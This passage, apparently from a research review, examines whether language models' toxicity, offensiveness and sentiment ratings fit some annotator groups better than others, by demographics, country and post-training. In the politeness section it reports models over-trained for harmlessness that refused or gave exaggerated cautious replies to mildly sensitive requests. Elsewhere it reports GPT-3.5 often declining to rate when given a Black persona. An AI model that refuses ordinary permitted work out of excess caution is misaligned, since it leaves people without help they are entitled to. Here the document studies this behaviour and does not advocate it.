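The number of annotators is a better candidate explanation. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reports about 12,000 ratings of the POPQUORN comments, 79% of them from White annotators and 13% from Black annotators. Comments averaged about 6.4 ratings from White annotators, but those rated by any Black annotator averaged only about 1.6 ratings from Black annotators. An average over one or two people mostly reflects their personal taste, so any model's error will be larger than for an average over more people.

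The effect can be large. Suppose that individual ratings vary around their group's true average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a model's own errors also have a standard deviation of 1 point, for both groups. With normally distributed errors, the expected distances from the two observed averages are

$$0.8\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{6.4}} \approx 0.86 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{1.6}} \approx 1.02$$

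The model would look 0.16 points closer to White annotators despite being equally accurate for both groups. That gap is well within the range Sun and colleagues found.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing models with one annotator at a time. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled texts from four datasets, using three prompts each, and the researchers recorded whether each label matched each annotator's. The estimated probability of a match was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. The group that the models matched more often also changed with the dataset. All three models matched White annotators more often on POPQUORN, but non-White annotators more often on the toxicity posts in NLPositionality, a dataset rated by volunteers online.

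How much the annotators disagreed about the text was by far the best predictor of a match. This is partly arithmetic, since no single label can match most annotators when their labels are scattered. The evidence against a strong demographic effect is the small size of the group differences. But the method could miss some differences, because it treats a rating one point away the same as one four points away and puts Black, Asian and all other non-White annotators in one category.

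Alipour and colleagues analyzed these groups separately. They measured how well labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash correlated with each group's average, using about 220,000 annotations from five datasets on offensive or hateful language. Most group differences appeared in some datasets and vanished or reversed in others. The only one that held in all five was that both models correlated less well with Black annotators than with White ones. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, with the number of White ratings per text calculated from the sizes of the datasets.

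| Dataset | White ratings per text | Correlation with White annotators | Correlation with Black annotators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality | 9.2 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| POPQUORN | 6.4 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 2.0 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1.9 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The gap is widest in the two datasets where the White average comes from the most people. Unequal numbers of annotators would produce this pattern, because an average of fewer people's ratings is noisier, and noise lowers its correlation with a model's ratings. If a single person's ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a model that followed both groups equally well, and had a correlation of 0.67 with White annotators on POPQUORN, would have a correlation of about 0.50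 with Black annotators. The observed correlation is 0.42, so noise could account for roughly two thirds of the gap. The gap on POPQUORN roughly halved when the researchers used each group's majority label instead of its average. This is also consistent with noise, because a majority vote gains less from extra annotators than an average does.

Some difference between racial groups probably remains. Alipour and colleagues also predicted whether a model's rating would exactly match a single annotator's. Gender, ethnicity and dataset together explained very little, with a pseudo-$R^2$ (a rough measure of explained variation) of 0.015. Adding the difficulty of the text, the annotator's own rating, the agreement within the annotator's group and the annotator's sensitivity raised this to 0.213. With these factors held constant, the models still matched Black annotators about 3 percentage points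 less often than White ones.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, similarly found that the ratings of 23 open models were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings with the spread of ratings in each group. They also checked their group comparisons against human ratings of matched density, which makes unequal numbers a less likely explanation. For models trained as assistants, the gap between White and Black annotators was equivalent to shifting about a fifth of the probability by one point on the scale.

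Sun and colleagues found large gaps partly because they compared models' ratings with averages that varied widely in quality. Brown and colleagues used a coarse measure and merged groups, which partly explains why their gaps were small. A modest gap between Black and White annotators remains in most of the checks.

None of this establishes over-rating, since neither a distance from a group's ratings nor a correlation with them shows whether the model scored higher. The strongest evidence of direction in these studies is that Alipour and colleagues' models more often matched the more sensitive annotators, meaning those who rated a text higher than others who rated it. That would be expected if the models rated offensiveness higher than most people do, but counting matches does not measure how much higher.

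### Annotators over 50

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested more recent models on POPQUORN while developing a method for correcting model ratings with a few human ones. They took 1,000 ratings from each task and compared each model's overall estimate with the figure for each age group. These were the errors of GPT-5.2 without scored examples, in percentage points:

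| Age of annotators | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 14.1 | 4.1 |
| 35–49 | 18.4 | 6.9 |
| 50 and over | 27.9 | 11.5 |

The errors are at least twice as large for the oldest group, but they are given without signs. If all three offensiveness errors have the same sign, GPT-5.2 may have rated the comments as more offensive than every group did, with the over-50s finding them least offensive. It may equally have rated them as less offensive than every group did, in which case the over-50s found them most offensive.

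Some other models' errors are too large to be underestimates. People rated 32% of comments as offensive, so a model could underestimate that rate by at most 32 points. Averaged over demographic groups, the error was 37.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 45.9 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for Mistral Large 3, so these models must have over-rated offensiveness. Mistral's figure implies that it rated nearly every comment as offensive. How serious this is depends on the score at which a comment counts as offensive. If that score is 2 out of 5, a model could produce such an error by giving bland comments a 2 where people gave a 1. Adding ten scored examples to the prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error to 6.0 points, which suggests that much of the original error came from how the model used the scale.

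The age result is tentative because the sample may reflect a few individuals. Each POPQUORN annotator rated about 50 comments, and only about a tenth of the sampled offensiveness ratings came from people over 50. Men in this sample rated comments as more offensive than women did, with averages of 1.77 and 1.58, but the averages are almost identical in the full dataset.

Mehrotra and colleagues also tested whether gpt-oss 120b's errors differed between groups on three other datasets, covering irony, sarcasm and hate speech. None of the 21 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But even when a model's error rates are equal across groups, the share of errors that are too high or too low can differ. In the hate-speech data, one group of annotators called 5% of the texts hateful and another 21%, while the model disagreed with both at similar rates, between 17% and 21%.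 If the groups labelled comparable texts, the model's mean signed errors against them differ by 16 percentage points.

### Insiders and outsiders

The direction is clearer in *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a dataset that separates raters who belong to the group a post is about (insiders) from those who don't (outsiders). It contains 2,520 machine-written posts from ToxiGen about eight groups, and another 4,302 items made by having GPT-4o write conversations around those posts. Three insiders and three outsiders rated each item from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group, so the outsiders were guessing how other people would feel.

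Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did, but rated posts about Asians as less toxic. When scores above 3 counted as toxic, outsiders and insiders disagreed on 27.5% of items. In most of these disagreements, outsiders rated the item toxic and insiders did not.

Chance could produce a figure like the 27.5%, because two sets of three people from the same group would also disagree often. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47, depending on the group. If alpha is 0.35 and the average ratings are normally distributed, chance alone would put two such sets on opposite sides of the cut-off for roughly 28% of posts. But chance should work equally in both directions, so it does not explain why outsiders' ratings were higher for some groups and lower for another.

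Suvarna and colleagues suggest that models do poorly on these posts because their developers have relied on outsiders' labels. They tested the models only against insiders, so they did not measure the resemblance directly. Their figures do allow a partial check. For each system they report the accuracy $a$ and the F1 score $F$, which combines the share of flagged posts that are toxic with the share of toxic posts flagged. From these, the share of all posts that a system correctly flags is

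$$t = \frac{F(1-a)}{2(1-F)}$$

If 40% of the 669 test posts are toxic, as in the whole dataset, the two error rates follow:

| System | Accuracy | Missed-case rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 6% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 12% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 11% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 18% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | 50% | 19% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 63.6% | 78% | 8% |
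| Perspective API | 58.6% | 87% | 11% |

The general-purpose models flagged nearly half of the posts that insiders considered harmless, so they erred in the same direction as outsiders did overall. The moderation tools mostly erred the other way, missing half or more of the toxic posts. Perspective API's high cut-off of 0.7 contributed to its misses.

The general models' false alarms may also come from a mismatch between the prompt and the insiders' rating scale. The prompt asked whether a statement was harmful, yes or no, while an insider's rating of 3 out of 5 counted as harmless. A model could agree with insiders that a post is moderately harmful and still produce a false alarm.

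A training experiment gives another reason to doubt that an outsider's view is the main problem. Suvarna and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on labels from either insiders or outsiders and tested it against insiders' labels. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 75.2% with insiders' labels and to 72.3% with outsiders' labels. If the model's errors had come mainly from resembling outsiders, more training on outsiders' labels should have helped little, but it produced about three quarters of the gain that insiders' labels did.

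Posts about Asians would best test whether a model rates toxicity like people outside the group a post is about or is just quick to flag posts. A model that rates like outsiders should under-rate the toxicity of posts about Asians and over-rate that of posts about women, while a model that is quick to flag should over-rate both. The published accuracy for each group can't distinguish these cases because it counts over-rating and under-rating alike.

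### Asking a model to rate as someone else

Results from 2026 are mostly discouraging for sociodemographic prompting, in which the prompt asks for the rating that a person of a stated age, gender, race or education would give. This is an obvious remedy if models match some groups better than others.

Occhipinti and colleagues scored each model against the same group's ratings with and without a profile in the prompt. Averaged over all groups, profiles made little difference to models trained as assistants, but they tended to move models closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. Profiles that combined two attributes moved models even further from minority groups. Since the human ratings were the same in both conditions, a shortage of minority annotators is a less likely explanation for this pattern than it would be for a difference between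 groups.

In one example from the paper, a profile changes the sign of the model's error. Four men and four women rated a profane comment criticising laws about women's bodies, and both groups averaged 2.5 out of 5. Without a profile, the average rating implied by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities is 3.5, about a point too high. A man's profile lowers it to 2.5, almost exactly right, and a woman's lowers it to 1.2, which is 1.3 points too low. The women disagreed sharply, with ratings of 1, 1, 3 and 5, but the model given a woman's profile put 84% of its probability on 1.

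Mehrotra and colleagues tested eight models and found that giving them a matching profile was unreliable. For people over 50, a matching profile raised GPT-5.2's error on offensiveness from 27.9 to 28.4 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's average error rose from 28.9 to 48.4 points and Llama 3 8B's from 45.9 to 64.3. With profiles, the errors of these last two models exceeded the human rate of 32%, so they were heavily over-rating offensiveness. Profiles sometimes helped, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6's error on politeness fell from 12.0 to 6.6 points.

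Refusals can also distort such comparisons. In Sun and colleagues' older tests, GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid offensiveness rating 71% of the time when asked how a Black person would rate a comment, compared with 1% when the prompt mentioned no group.

### Estimating a group's average

Models do better when asked about a group as a whole. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used 120 online comments, each of which at least 50 members of a gender group had judged toxic or not. They asked models and other people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct judgements by members of the group.

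This is possible because a few people are a poor sample of a group. If a share $p$ of the group finds a comment toxic, the average of $k$ members' yes-or-no judgements has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$. A model with bias $\mu$ and variance $V$ does better when

$$\mu^2 + V < \frac{p(1-p)}{k}$$

A model's estimates vary little, so even with a moderate bias they can be more accurate than the average of a small number $k$ of annotators from the group. When half the group finds a comment toxic, the average of four members is typically off by 25 percentage points. That error shrinks with more annotators, but asking the same model again does little to reduce its bias.

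People who guessed a group's views, including members of that group, tended to underestimate how many of its members would find a comment toxic. The models were less biased, and some overestimated the share. This over-rating was much milder than the false alarms on ModelCitizens.

A model can succeed at this task without capturing how groups differ. Men's and women's average ratings are often close, so a model that predicts how toxic people in general find a comment will do well for both. When Amin and colleagues separated sensitivity to group differences from general skill at rating, people still outperformed models in some conditions.

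## Cultural differences in how people rate

The annotators in those studies were mostly Americans. People from different countries may differ more, so mismatched rating habits may also explain part of the models' apparent error. A language model learns to rate from text and ratings produced by people who may not rate as a particular study's annotators do. The model could then interpret a comment exactly as the annotators do and still give it a different number.

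Cultures can differ in what offends people, how they express feelings, and how they use a rating scale. A joke about religion may offend readers in one country but not in another. One customer may call a faulty kettle useless, while another who is just as disappointed writes that it could have been better. Two people who find a comment equally rude may rate it 3 and 5. Any of these differences can make a model's score differ from a person's, but the model's interpretation of the text is still correct only if the difference is in how people use the scale.

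### Agreeing and extreme answers

In survey research, a response style is a habit of using a scale in a certain way, whatever the question. People with an agreeing (or "acquiescent") style tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. People with an extreme style favour the ends of the scale, and people with a middle style avoid them.

In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016) measured these habits in 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Participants rated 19 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). Nine statements ran in the opposite direction to the others, so a person who answered by content alone would rarely agree with all 19. The researchers measured agreeing by each participant's average answer, and extremity by the number of 1s and 6s. About 25% of the variance in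 agreeing and 26% of the variance in extremity lay between groups, and the rest lay between people in the same group. A typical group's average for either habit was therefore about half a standard deviation from the overall average, since $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$.

Researchers disagree more about which cultures have which style. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarises her earlier survey of 26 countries. People in northern and western Europe agreed less with survey statements, people in southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more, and Japan had the least agreement and the most middle answers. She found more agreement in countries where people accept large inequalities of power, but *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles* (Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues, 2005) found less, using about 18,000 questionnaires from employees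 in 19 nations. Both studies found more agreement in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group than on the individual.

It is also unclear whether an agreeing style carries over to rating texts, since calling a comment toxic differs from agreeing with a statement. Smith and colleagues also asked their participants how similar they were to people in short descriptions. Those who agreed most with the statements were not especially likely to call the described people similar to themselves, but extreme answering did carry over between the two formats.

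Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) used a task closer to annotation in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*. Participants in 22 samples rated the same 30 hypothetical people from short written descriptions, and the samples differed clearly in how often they chose extreme or neutral answers. Because everyone read about the same people, these differences are more likely to come from how participants used the scale.

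If annotators tend to choose the ends of a scale, a model could appear to avoid those ends. For example, if annotators give every mildly rude comment a 1 and every nasty one a 7, a model that answers 2 and 6 over-rates the mild comments and under-rates the nasty ones.

### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 online comments in English on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The comments came from two Jigsaw datasets, and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) later presented the ratings as a dataset of the same name.

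The published averages imply that the points run from 0 to 4. The table shows the two regions with the highest averages and the two with the lowest, along with the mean error a model would have if its own average on these comments were 1.00.

| Annotators' region | Average rating | Mean error of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Arab Culture | 1.19 | -0.19 |
| Latin America | 1.13 | -0.13 |
| Oceania | 0.80 | +0.20 |
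| Sinosphere (includes China) | 0.80 | +0.20 |

The same scores would be too low compared with ratings from Cairo and too high compared with ratings from Sydney. The regions with the highest and lowest ratings differ by 0.39 points, which is about 10% of the scale and roughly three times the typical mean error on toxicity in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study.

Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Age, gender and socio-economic status explain little of these differences. The $F$ statistic, which compares the variation between regions with the variation within them, was 31.5 with no controls, 26.8 controlling for age, 32.2 controlling for gender and 32.5 controlling for self-reported socio-economic status.

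Half the participants also read a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and words meant to insult a person or group. $F$ was 15.2 for them and 19.0 for the others. If the ratings were equally noisy in both halves, the regional averages were about a tenth closer together with the definition, so most of the difference between regions remained. But the definition covered only the top of the scale, and describing every point might have reduced the difference further.

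Countries within a region also differed. Participants in China averaged below 0.6, while those in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2. Age may partly explain the Chinese figure, since more than two thirds of the Chinese participants were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half everywhere else. The regional differences remained when the researchers left China out.

Individuals differed far more than countries did. Differences between people explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, country 2.9% and region 0.7%. Culture matters more for averages than for single ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.35 points, these shares imply that a person's own tendencies typically shift their ratings by about 0.85 points, and their country and region together by about 0.26. Averaging over 100 people from one country reduces the personal part to about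 0.09 points but does not reduce the part due to country and region. A researcher who recruits all the annotators in one country can therefore get a very stable average that is still well away from another country's.

The regional averages alone can't show whether people in Egypt take more offence or just give higher numbers. But the regions disagreed most, on average, about comments that mention groups such as Muslims or transgender people, which suggests that what offends people does differ. *D3CODE* also lists a comment that accuses a politician of preying on children and mocks Christians who defend him. Most raters in Oceania found it offensive and most in the Arab region did not, although the Arab region had the higher average overall. A general habit of choosing high numbers would not produce that reversal. This is weaker evidence, because the comment was one of the most disputed, and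 with as few as three raters per region, chance will produce some reversals among 4,554 comments.

Davani and colleagues attribute part of the regional difference to moral values. Participants who scored a point above their country's average for caring for others on a values questionnaire rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. But the questionnaire also used a five-point scale. Someone who favours high numbers would appear both more caring and more easily offended, so response style could explain part of this link.

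Language is another complication. All the participants said they were fluent in English, and they could mark comments they did not understand. People in North America, western Europe and Oceania marked about 6% of comments this way, compared with about 2% for people in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. Regions with many native speakers probably did not understand less, so some participants elsewhere may have guessed at unfamiliar slang and rated the comments anyway.

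The study included one automatic rater, Perspective API, whose scores averaged 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Converted to that scale, the human ratings averaged 0.30 in the Arab region and 0.20 in the Sinosphere, so Perspective appears to over-rate by about twice as much when compared with the Sinosphere annotators. Perspective's scores do not measure severity, so it may not be over-rating at all, but the 0.10 difference between the two gaps comes entirely from the annotators.

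### Praise and criticism in French and Japanese

Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, tested whether models' sentiment errors depend on the language. They took 500 French and 500 Japanese product reviews from Amazon, half positive (4 or 5 stars) and half negative (1 or 2 stars). Three large language models and mDeBERTa, an older kind of language model, labelled each review positive or negative. The table shows the errors out of 250 positive and 250 negative reviews in each language.

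| Language | Model | Positive reviews called negative | Negative reviews called positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 |
| French | GPT-5.4 | 21 | 2 |
| French | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 2 |
| French | mDeBERTa | 20 | 19 |
| Japanese | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 8 |
| Japanese | GPT-5.4 | 14 | 6 |
| Japanese | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Japanese | mDeBERTa | 19 | 39 |

In French, the three large models were 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate on positive reviews than on negative ones. Rajiv and colleagues describe this as undercounting positive sentiment by 5 to 8 points, but the undercount across all the reviews is smaller because half of them were negative. The models labelled 46% to 48% of the French reviews positive, when 50% were. In Japanese, none of the three models leaned significantly either way, and any lean was also towards the negative.

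This is direct evidence against a universal positive lean in sentiment ratings. The result also can't come from a preference for certain numbers on a rating scale, because the models answered with one of two words.

The evidence that culture causes the French errors is much weaker. Rajiv and colleagues found that 67% to 79% of the French reviews wrongly called negative contained words such as "mais" (but) or "problème", and suggest that the models gave these words too much weight. But "mais" is very common, and they do not report how many of the correctly labelled positive reviews also contained it. The stars are also an imperfect standard. A customer who is happy with a lamp may give it four stars but write mostly about its short cable, and someone reading only the text could reasonably call the review negative. French readers could settle whether this explains the errors by labelling the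 same reviews without seeing the stars.

The Japanese results fit a cultural explanation better, but only for the older model, mDeBERTa. It labelled 39 negative reviews as positive, and nearly all of them were indirect. Some praised the design before describing how the product failed. The large models labelled 82% to 85% of the same reviews as negative.

### Separating habits from opinions

The usual way to remove response styles is to standardise each person's ratings. If person $p$ gives item $i$ the rating $r_{pi}$, and that person's ratings have the average $\bar r_p$ and standard deviation $s_p$, the standardised rating is

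$$z_{pi} = \frac{r_{pi} - \bar r_p}{s_p}$$

An annotator who rates four comments 1, 1, 2 and 4 then gets the same standardised ratings as one who rates them 3, 3, 4 and 6.

Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, used this method on ratings of music. They asked 361 listeners in Argentina, Italy and Japan to rate short clips from 1 to 5 on qualities such as sweetness, sourness, sadness and heat. The average rating was 2.69 in Japan, and 1.98 and 1.97 in the other two countries. Japanese listeners also chose a 1 or a 5 in 26% of their ratings, compared with 48% in Argentina and 47% in Italy. Country accounted for a modest part of the variation in ratings before standardising (a partial $\eta^2$ of 0.069) and almost none afterwards (under 0.001).

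Spanio and colleagues conclude that most of the difference in overall level came from how people used the scale, but their calculation can't establish this. Standardising gives every person an average of zero, so every country's average must also be about zero. Even if Japanese listeners really had heard more of everything in the music, standardising would still have removed the difference. Smith and colleagues warn that standardising can remove real differences along with the response style.

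After standardisation, the countries still differed about as much as before in which descriptions they matched to which clips. For example, listeners in Italy and Japan mostly heard rough, dissonant clips as sour, while those in Argentina heard them as bitter. A habit of choosing high or central numbers would not explain these differences.

The Japanese results also show how avoiding the ends of a scale can look like giving high ratings. Harzing found that Japanese respondents agreed the least and chose the middle the most, while Spanio and colleagues found that Japanese participants gave the highest ratings. Both findings could be true, because avoiding the ends raises a person's average when most answers belong near the bottom of the scale. But this habit can't be the main reason for the regional differences in *D3CODE*, because Harzing also found many middle answers in China, and the Chinese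 participants in *D3CODE* gave the lowest offensiveness ratings.

Standardising both the model's scores and the annotators' also removes the average over-rating that researchers want to explain, because it makes the mean error zero. They can still compare how the model and the annotators order the texts. Harzing reports that asking people to rank items removes response styles completely, but rankings also show only the order of the texts, not whether the model over-rates them on average.

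Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used an artificial rater instead. They compared ten language models' answers to questions about values with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. To check whether response styles could explain why models agreed more with some groups, they added an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. On a scale from 0 to 1, its distance from a person who answers $x$ is

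$$\left|x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

so it agrees most with groups that stay near the middle. If real models agree with the same groups, the reason may be how those groups answer and not what they believe.

The midpoint rater agreed with some groups more than others, but it did not reproduce the real models' main pattern, which was to agree most with richer and better-educated people. Response style may still matter for some groups, and for models that often chose the middle themselves, such as Mistral Large. One weakness of the test is that people with truly moderate opinions also answer near the middle.

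A midpoint rater would also be useful in studies of text ratings, but only for assessing the size of errors. Its mean error would be 0.39 points lower against annotators from the Arab region than against those from the Sinosphere, as it would be for any other model. Its mean absolute error would show how much closer one group's ratings are than another's to those of a model that ignores the text.

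### Do these habits cause the models' errors?

None of these studies shows that cultural differences in rating explain the models' positive errors. The differences between groups of people are large enough to reverse the sign of a small mean error, so the choice of annotators matters. But to support the explanation, a study would also have to show that a model learned one group's rating habits and applies them to everyone.

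*D3CODE* puts a rough limit on how much such a mismatch could explain. A model that had learned the average habits of all eight regions would over-rate offensiveness by at most a quarter of a point, or 6% of the scale, compared with the lowest-rating region. That would account for the typical mean error on toxicity, but not the much larger errors on search relevance or essays. A shared habit also can't explain why some of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's models over-rated sentences that others under-rated. The models were compared with the same annotators, so they would have to have learned different habits.

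*CuBEs* (2026), a study of models as judges, comes closer to testing the hypothesis. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji recruited 60 annotators, five from each of 12 countries, to read short scenes and say whether a chatbot was at fault, for example by stereotyping someone or encouraging a delusion. The scenes tested 11 questions about where to draw the line, and the majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of them. For at least four, the majority said yes in some countries and no in others. They also report that models' labels varied less between countries than people's did, as though the models applied one standard everywhere. A model that did this would be too lenient for strict countries and too harsh for lenient ones.

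The study's design leaves other explanations open. Each country's annotators read their own version of the scenes, so annotators in different countries were not judging the same texts. Annotators within a country also agreed poorly, with an overall kappa of 0.28. When five people disagree that much, their majority label will vary from country to country by chance, which would make human labels look more varied than a model's even if every country had the same standard. The models also agreed best with annotators in countries where annotators agreed with each other, as one would expect if noise were part of the problem.

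A better test would cross texts, annotators and models, so that people from every country and every model rate the same texts. Let $t_{ic}$ be how toxic text $i$ seems to people in country $c$, $a_c$ how far their habits shift the numbers up or down, and $b_c$ how far they stretch them towards the ends. Their average rating is then

$$h_{ic} = a_c + b_c\,t_{ic}$$

If $m$ marks the same quantities for a model, its error on the text is

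$$e_{ic} = (a_m - a_c) + (b_m t_{im} - b_c t_{ic})$$

An ordinary comparison measures only the total. To separate the parts, researchers could add short descriptions that people everywhere are likely to understand in the same way, as Mõttus and colleagues did, and use the ratings of those descriptions to estimate $a$ and $b$ for each country and model. The texts should come from several languages and be translated into the others, so that no group reads only translations. Everyone should rate the texts for civility as well as toxicity, to distinguish a preference for high numbers from a stricter view of toxicity.

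If habits of scale use cause the errors, correcting for $a$ and $b$ should remove most of the error relative to each country's annotators. If the remaining errors are large and depend on the subject, such as religion or sex, differences in what offends people are the more likely cause.

Even that result would not show where a model's habits came from, since a habit such as a tendency to agree might come from post-training rather than a national rating style. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on politeness ratings from different countries, then having each copy rate toxicity. If a copy trained on ratings from people who avoid the ends of the scale also avoided them when rating toxicity, it would have learned how those people use the scale as well as what they consider polite.

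## Politeness, safety training and what base models show

A model's tendencies in rating may also come from post-training, which turns a base model (trained only to predict text) into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with example conversations for the model to imitate. In preference training, which follows, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and the assistant learns to write more like the preferred ones. If those answers tend to be polite, encouraging and harmless, the assistant might show the same qualities in its ratings.

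Politeness would lower a model's toxicity ratings, whereas caution would raise them. The errors could also arise without post-training. A model might be biased towards high numbers, or towards rating texts as pleasant because most of its training text was pleasant.

The table shows the mean error that each explanation predicts, with civility ratings and base models added to the earlier comparison.

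| Explanation | Sentiment | Toxicity | Civility | Already in the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness from post-training | above zero | below zero | above zero | no |
| Caution about harm from post-training | no clear prediction | above zero | below zero | no |
| Expecting pleasant text | above zero | below zero | above zero | yes |
| Favouring high numbers | above zero | above zero | above zero | possibly |

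Politeness and an expectation of pleasant text predict the same errors in all three ratings, so only a base model can tell them apart.

### Positive writing and positive ratings

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gave early evidence that preference training makes a model's writing more positive. Models completed sentences about people of various races and religions, such as one beginning "The Atheist man was very", and a separate program scored the sentiment of the results. Preference-trained models wrote much more positive sentences than plain language models did. The scoring program was not very reliable, though. Bai and colleagues questioned the near-zero score it gave to a sentence about an atheist who doubted religious dogma and wanted to base his ethics on reason.

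Their paper also has the best-known example of excessive caution. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to training the models too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. To be harmless, a model only has to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. A model that learned to treat almost any sensitive request as harmful might also readily label comments toxic, but they did not test this.

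A model that writes positively doesn't necessarily rate text positively. A tactful teacher can write "a promising start" on a weak essay and still give it a low mark. A model that writes cheerfully could even give ratings that are too low, if it uses its own style as the baseline for judging ordinary sentences. And a model that rates sentiment too high should write too gloomily when asked for a neutral sentence, because it would choose one that it rates as neutral but people find slightly negative.

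Some models write only slightly more positively than people. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) scored the sentiment of sentences from people and three models on a scale from -1 to 1. People's sentences averaged 0.14, Gemma's 0.15, Llama's 0.16 and GPT-4o's 0.26.

Politeness in models is also not always warm. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, had people and models comment on performances of varying quality, such as a piano piece. The speaker's goal was to be informative, kind, or both. In one experiment, the speaker chose from eight phrases, such as "was bad" and "wasn't terrible". When the goal was to be informative about a poor performance, people often chose "was bad", while models sometimes chose something softer. In another, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3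 wrote their own comments. They relied too much on hedging and other ways of keeping a polite distance, even where people would offer a compliment or show interest. Such guarded writing gives little reason to expect inflated sentiment ratings.

The phrase-choosing experiment included four base models and their post-trained versions. Zhao and Hawkins correlated each model's choices when it had no stated goal with its choices when the goal was kindness. If post-training made kindness the default, this correlation should have risen. It rose only for the smallest model, whose choices barely resembled people's, and fell in the other three pairs. The falls may not mean much either, since for Qwen2.5 72B the correlation with kindness fell from 0.73 to 0.54, but the correlation with informativeness fell by about as much, from 0.75 to 0.55. The results show no sign of a general shift towards kindness.

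Preference training can even push writing towards neutral. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The sentiment of the summaries varied 30% to 40% less after preference training than after training only to imitate examples. A phrase like "deeply concerning" might give way to a plain statement of fact. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the preference-trained ones more neutral.

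Krasitskii and colleagues attribute most of this to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point during preference training. That is hard to accept, because the starting point was the more expressive model, so a stronger penalty should have preserved more of the sentiment. Instead, the variance fell from 0.210 before preference training to 0.184 with the weakest penalty and 0.073 with the strongest. Until someone explains this discrepancy, both the cause and the size of the effect are in doubt.

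If the same pull towards neutral also affected ratings, positive texts would score too low and negative ones too high. In a collection of mostly negative texts, the model could then seem to over-rate texts in general, when it would be over-rating only the negative ones.

### Gains, losses and a base model

If a base model leans towards the positive, post-training can't be the only source of that lean. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) found such a lean in a base model, although its questions were about feelings towards money, not about texts.

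They told each model that it would pick one of two shapes, with a 50% chance of winning or losing a stated sum between £0.20 and £12. The model then rated how that win or loss would feel, from -50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Each outcome had its own prompt, and each of nine post-trained models produced answers for 30 simulated participants. Marks and Vollberg fitted curves to the ratings, with the feeling about a gain or a loss of $x$ pounds given by

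$$f(\text{gain}) = \beta_g\,x^{\rho_g} \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(\text{loss}) = -\beta_l\,x^{\rho_l}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the feeling about £1, and $\rho$ sets how quickly the feeling grows with the sum. Every $\rho$ was 0.37 or lower, so a win ten times as large felt at most 2.3 times as good.

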